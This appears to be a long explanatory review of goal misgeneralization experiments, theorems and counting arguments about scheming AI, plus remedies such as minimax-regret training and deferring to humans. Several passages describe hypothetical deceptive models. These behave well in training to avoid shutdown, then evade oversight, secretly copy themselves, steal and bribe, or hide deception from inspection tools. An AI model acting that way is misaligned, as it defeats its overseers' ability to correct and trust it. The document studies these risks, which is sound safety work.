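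### Perfect ambiguity is not required

In the original CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the end, so the goals "get the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behavior. Other experiments show that an agent can learn a proxy goal instead of the intended one even when the training data contain evidence against the proxy.

Monster Gridworld is a game in which an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one for each collision with a monster. Shields are worth no points, but each can destroy a monster. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once they are gone. Shah and colleagues trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step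 episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

The short episodes contained the information needed to separate the goals. The agents gained points for eating apples but never for picking up shields, so a learner could have learned from these events that shields were only a means. But a policy that overvalued shields still did well in 25 steps, so training did little to correct it. This ambiguity is looser than the experimental ambiguity of Amin and Singh, in which the candidate reward functions fit the observed behaviour equally well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formally models the looser condition, in which situations that separate the goals can be rare in training but still present.

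The agents trained on 25 steps ended up somewhere between collecting shields regardless of everything else and behaving as intended, so "the proxy" is a simplification of what they learned.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in two other games. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering keys was nearly always worthwhile. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. In a maze where cheese always lay in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. Varying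 2% of levels helped a lot in CoinRun, but these results show that 2% is not a general rule for how much variety is enough.

A system can also cause the distribution shift itself, as the Monster Gridworld agents did by destroying the monsters. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned points by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to limit its chopping.

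The last example involves no reward and no change to the network. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked arithmetic examples. Each example had an expression with two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher asked suitable questions when a new expression had one or three unknowns. When it had none, as in 6 + 2, the model still asked a question, such as "What's 6?". The prompt's opening instructions had mentioned expressions with zero unknowns and described asking only for unknown values, but Gopher followed the pattern in the examples instead. Whether "ask at least one question" is a goal or just a copied format is debatable under either definition.

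### Language models and the answer that was always A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) tests the idea on language models trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment used school mathematics problems converted into multiple-choice questions with four options. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the 1,266 training questions, while its position varied in the other. Every reward for correctness was accurate in both versions, but in the first a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A.

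The experiment used ten models, each trained with up to three random seeds: five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion, and two Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion. The test set had 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored roughly 67% after training on questions with varied answer positions, but 26% after training on questions where the answer was always A, when it chose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1-8B, the same change in training lowered accuracy from 82% to 31% and raised the share of A answers from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, but size alone did not predict which models would fail.

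The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, so Mishra and colleagues could look for answers in which the reasoning was right but the choice was wrong. In one example, a model correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. The researchers counted such cases with a numeric check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and with a second language model, which judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the average share of all test questions counted as such cases, first by the numeric check and then by the second model. "Retrained" models were trained for 200 more steps with varied positions.

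| Model | Varied positions | Always A | Always A, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0.0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0.0% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |

The two measures give very different results for Qwen2.5-3B, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But both rise sharply in three of these four models. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 74% of the questions wrong, so its reasoning was right in somewhere between two fifths and three fifths of its errors.

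This is unusually direct evidence for the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition, because the model shows the skill in the same answer where it fails to use it. The case for goal misgeneralization is weaker under Langosco and colleagues' definition. "Always output A" is about as simple as a device can be, so describing the model as an agent with the goal of choosing A explains little more. Despite the paper's title, the failure is not reward hacking in the sense used earlier, because the models score badly on the shuffled test under the training reward.

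The tendency to choose A spread to other questions. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after unbiased training. Mishra and colleagues also asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, and never when it was option B. The model had learned to prefer a position and showed no sign of preferring violence. Most of the larger models chose killing close to 0% of the time in either position.

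Retraining removed the habit unevenly. Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning and choices matched again on the mathematics questions, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. On the MMLU questions, two of Qwen2.5-1.5B's three seeds still chose A about 84% of the time, and two seeds of Llama 3.2-3B did so 76% and 72% of the time. A developer who checked only the mathematics scores could have missed that the habit remained.

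The training schedule may have encouraged the shortcut. Models first learned to give only a letter, then to answer before reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. In the first two stages they could not write out their reasoning before answering, which probably made "choose A" easier to learn than arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues caution that they studied only one regularity, which they deliberately made strong, and that their tests outside mathematics were small.

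### What designed demonstrations cannot show about frequency

Most of these researchers chose a regularity because they expected a system to rely on it, then chose a test that would reveal that reliance. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary training produces one, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge about many of their own examples.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. Reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions alone then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B-labelled questions from 40% to zero, because the model almost always answered as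 Alice. The researchers had trained both policies into the model beforehand, and they describe the results as existence proofs that may not resemble natural failures.

Cases that nobody designed are better evidence that the problem arises in practice, but there are few of them. The agent that followed the anti-expert is one, and InstructGPT's shoplifting advice is a disputed second. Both were noticed because something went wrong, and there is no count of systems that met a similar shift and behaved as intended. Mishra and colleagues' ten models provide a total against which to count failures, but only for models whose training data had a perfect shortcut built in.

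Estimating how often goal misgeneralization occurs would require situations that researchers had not selected for their results. Shah and colleagues suggest varying, at test time, features that stayed constant in training and measuring what fraction of them cause goal misgeneralization. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines in a systematic range of new mazes, though the frequencies in these small mazes may not carry over to deployed systems.

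## Whether ambiguity makes an unintended goal likely

The experiments show that a system can learn the wrong goal from correct feedback. The argument that this could make powerful AI systems dangerous has four premises:

1. Several goals fit the training data.
2. Some of those goals call for very bad behaviour in situations that training did not cover.
3. Training may produce a system that pursues one of these goals.
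4. The system stays capable enough in the new situations to do harm.

For complicated tasks, the first two claims are hard to deny, because many conditions stay constant throughout training and a goal can depend on any of them. Most of the disagreement is about the word "may" in the third, since an outcome that developers cannot rule out might have a probability of one half or one in a billion.

### What the theorems establish

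Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the first three premises formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every set of conditions available for training. A second goal *substantially diverges* from the intended one if, under some other conditions, every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the intended one. They state in Lemma 1 that training may produce a system that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one.

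The proof uses an agent that pursues the divergent goal optimally everywhere. In training, this agent also behaves optimally for the intended goal, because the two goals have the same optimal policies there. The lemma assumes that training may output any agent that behaves optimally in training, so training may output this one.

The impossibility result depends mostly on that assumption, which Friedl and colleagues call *indifference*. A training method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The definition involves no probabilities, so a method that produced the intended agent 999,999 times in a million would still count as indifferent if the developers could not rule out the divergent one. If they knew that the method's inductive bias ruled it out, the lemma would not apply. The paper's abstract leaves out the indifference assumption, which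 makes the result sound stronger than it is.

Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study how to train an AI system to answer questions honestly when its developers cannot check every answer. In their example, a system learns to label code as correct or faulty from a human engineer's labels. The system could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say.

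Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug seven times in ten, and the system can recognize that bug. Calling such code correct then matches the engineer's label 70% of the time, so any system that earns the highest possible reward will call the code correct despite recognizing the bug. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, every system that performs optimally in training will be dishonest if the engineer makes learnable mistakes of this kind. Occasional slips don't have this effect. If the engineer overlooked the bug only three times in ten, the honest answer would earn more reward.

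Now suppose the engineer labels everything correctly in training but would make mistakes on harder code later. Reporting the truth and predicting the engineer's labels are then both optimal in training, and a training method that favors neither may produce a system that does either. The bad outcome is possible in this case, whereas wrong feedback guarantees it. Removing systematic errors from feedback is therefore worthwhile, even though it cannot determine which goal the system learns.

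### A system that behaves well on purpose

A system that pursues the wrong goal does little harm if it loses its capabilities in new situations. Friedl and colleagues' lemma doesn't help predict whether it will, because the agent in the proof is constructed to be fully capable in every situation.

Shah and colleagues give a reason to expect capability and a wrong goal to occur together. They describe two hypothetical AI systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. The *intended model* does its task as the designers want. The *deceptive model* has some other goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically in training, so even a perfect scoring method cannot distinguish them. After training, the deceptive model looks for ways to get around human oversight.

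The deceptive model can pass training only because it understands its situation and plans ahead, and it would still have those abilities afterwards. But the example assumes that such a system exists, without evidence that training would produce one. Shah and colleagues also tell a more detailed story about an AI system that writes code and whose goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts it. At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. Once the system understands that researchers are monitoring it, it secretly runs copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

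The ambiguity here has a different source from that in CoinRun. "Reach the end of the level" fitted the CoinRun training data because the coin was always there. The deceptive model's goal fits because the model behaves well for strategic reasons, and almost any long-term goal could give it such reasons.

### Counting goals

Some researchers have argued that this variety of goals makes deception likely, an argument Joe Carlsmith examines in the report *Scheming AIs*. A *schemer* is a system that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Suppose that training rewards a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as getting gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself, while a schemer could have any of a huge range of goals. More schemers than non-schemers therefore fit the training data,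 so without further information we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument* and does not rely on it. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people still build cars, because they don't arrange the parts at random. Training isn't random either. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each goal of any other kind, and each step of training could halve the number of candidates. Then 100 steps would offset the difference, and a large training run has many more steps than that. It also matters what we count. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the number of restaurants is still a poor guide to where Bob ate, because he may prefer Mexican food.

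A looser argument, the *hazy counting argument*, does persuade Carlsmith. Carlsmith reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that counting arguments depend on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome, and that this principle is invalid in general. They also point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fit their training data but fail on new examples (overfitting), because there are far more ways to be wrong on new examples than to be right. Trained networks usually generalize well, so an inductive bias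 must be favouring some solutions over others, and counting goals does not account for that bias.

Carlsmith replied that people who knew nothing about neural networks would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously, even though it turned out not to be the usual result. The success of neural networks on new examples counts against scheming only if the bias behind that success also disfavours schemers. Carlsmith asked which property of non-schemers the bias would favour. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but while a schemer has to do the extra reasoning that deception requires, it may have a simpler goal than an honest system.

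The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs that produce each behaviour, and that simple behaviours have many more of them. For example, suppose every program has 100 bits. If a simple rule takes 20 bits, the other 80 can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement the rule. If memorizing the training examples takes 60 bits, only 40 are left to determine what the program does on everything else, so there are at most 2⁴⁰ such programs. This way of counting predicts good generalization, so the success of neural networks does not refute it. Belrose and Pope's side of the debate doubted that this reasoning about programs applies to neural networks.

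The objection works against the strict counting argument, which Carlsmith had already declined to endorse. The hazy counting argument is harder to refute but also hard to turn into a probability. Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about inductive biases could quickly outweigh any counting argument, and some such evidence now exists for simpler systems.

### What settles the choice in practice

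Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in small mazes. Some agents had one goal object throughout, while others were trained on a second object after the first. The researchers then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Training did not determine which object of a pair an agent should choose.

The agents nevertheless had fairly coherent preferences. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, based on three quarters of that agent's choices. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

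Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape. An agent trained to reach a red cross later went for crosses more than for red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new one. After training on a red cross, an agent that had already learned to reach red diamonds valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Two agents with identical final training can therefore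 pursue different goals.

Brown and Young then tried to predict preferences from training history alone. Their model represents each agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulates how training would change them. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when they considered only the choice between the two objects and excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither. These figures come from the same agents used to fit the model. But when they held out a quarter of the training histories, the model's average error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153. A model that assigns equal probability to all outcomes had an average error of 0.368. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

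These results count against treating all the goals that fit as equally likely. The favoured goal may still be unintended, since an agent meant to seek red objects could easily learn to seek crosses. The type of image-processing network that Brown and Young used is also known to favour shape. They trained each agent with only one random seed, although seeds made a large difference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes.

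Barzdukas and colleagues prove a result that suggests why early training might matter so much. They consider an idealized system that chooses among several fixed policies, each with a certain probability, or weight. Training changes only the weights. The logarithm of a policy's weight, up to a constant shared by all the policies, changes at the rate

weight × (the policy's reward − the average reward).

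Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and the first two each exceed it by 0.2. The first policy's weight then grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the gap between them widens even though both earn the same reward. If one of them pursues the intended goal and the other a proxy, whichever starts with more weight will extend its lead. The effect requires a worse policy to displace, and it weakens as that policy disappears.

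Their experiment with Alice and Bob tests a different part of the theory. Each character refused the questions the other answered, so the two policies earned different rewards. When the researchers trained the model on B-labelled questions instead, it almost always answered as Bob. The experiment shows that training selects the policy that earns more, but it does not test what happens when two policies earn the same.

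There is less evidence about what determines the choice in ordinary language models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. They took 66 values from the AI company Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, and had enough data to train on 49 of them with both of their methods. The similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The best measures based on the models' internal activity reached 0.45. Developers may therefore be able to forecast some side effects before training by using these internal measures, but not by reading the descriptions.

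### Training on situations that separate the goals

If inductive bias might favour the wrong goal, developers can try to remove the ambiguity. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses what happens when pursuing the proxy is optimal for the intended goal in all but a few *distinguishing* training situations, where it can do badly on that goal.

Suppose 1% of training situations and 95% of deployment situations are distinguishing. Returns range from 0 to 1, and training stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average return. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in 99% of training situations and at most 1 in the rest, so its average loss is at most 0.01 and training may stop there. If the policy loses more than 0.8 in each distinguishing situation in deployment, its average loss there is more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

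This is an instance of the paper's first theorem, which applies whenever the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than the tolerance. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. A policy that pursues the intended goal would also meet the tolerance, and the theorem does not indicate which one training would produce.

The proposed remedy is to minimize the policy's maximum regret instead of maximizing its average return. An adversary chooses the training situations to make the policy's regret as high as possible. Against the proxy policy, it would choose only distinguishing situations, where the regret is above 0.8. A policy that acts correctly in every situation has no regret, so minimizing maximum regret would rule out the proxy policy. The second theorem guarantees that any policy whose maximum regret is within 0.02 of the minimum also earns a return within 0.02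 of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of situations.

The researchers tested approximate versions of this method in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of training mazes. In CoinRun, a much smaller share, 2%, had greatly reduced the failure. All the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1% of mazes. In a second game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training also produced the intended behaviour when the cheese was off the dish in 1% of mazes.

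In the third game, a version of Keys and Chests, the more flexible of the two regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. Calculating regret requires the best return a policy could achieve, which the adversary usually has to estimate from the best result so far. These estimates were misleading because high returns were hard to reach by luck when there were few chests. When the researchers supplied the true best return, the same method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

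The method needs situations that distinguish the intended goal from unintended ones. When there were none to begin with, it worked only if the adversary could create them by editing mazes. The method also needs a correct reward in those situations. If an engineer forgot to penalize lava, an adversary that added more lava to the training maps would not help. A learned reward may be no better because, under the transfer theorem, it can be wrong by any amount once the environment changes.

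### Asking when the candidate goals disagree

Another option, suggested by Shah and colleagues, is to keep all the hypotheses that fit the ambiguous training data and defer to people when the hypotheses disagree. An assistant that kept both "book restaurants" and "book what Alice prefers" as possible goals would have no reason to check with Alice before the pandemic. When she asked for a video call, the two goals would lead to different bookings, and the assistant would ask her which she wanted. This doesn't require anyone to foresee the pandemic, but somebody has to be available to answer in time.

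Besides the computation required, the difficulty is deciding how much disagreement between hypotheses should trigger a question. If the system acts only when an action is acceptable under every hypothesis, it may ask constantly, because almost anything new will be unacceptable under at least one. If it weights the hypotheses by probability, its behaviour depends heavily on its initial weights. An assistant that began 99% sure that Alice's goal was restaurants would still be 99% sure after any number of restaurant dinners, since both hypotheses predict them equally well.

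The intended goal also has to be among the hypotheses. Developers often approximate the full set of hypotheses with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks. But Langosco and colleagues' agents learned the same unintended goals across random seeds. An ensemble of such agents would all run past the coin, so no disagreement would trigger a request for help.

Both remedies have trouble with the deceptive model, because it could behave well in any situation that it recognized as training. Shah and colleagues note that such a model must represent, somewhere in its internal computation, that its designers would not approve of what it is doing. Researchers who could read that computation could penalize the deception without finding a situation that provokes it. But the penalty might instead produce a model that also hides its deception from the tools used to inspect it.
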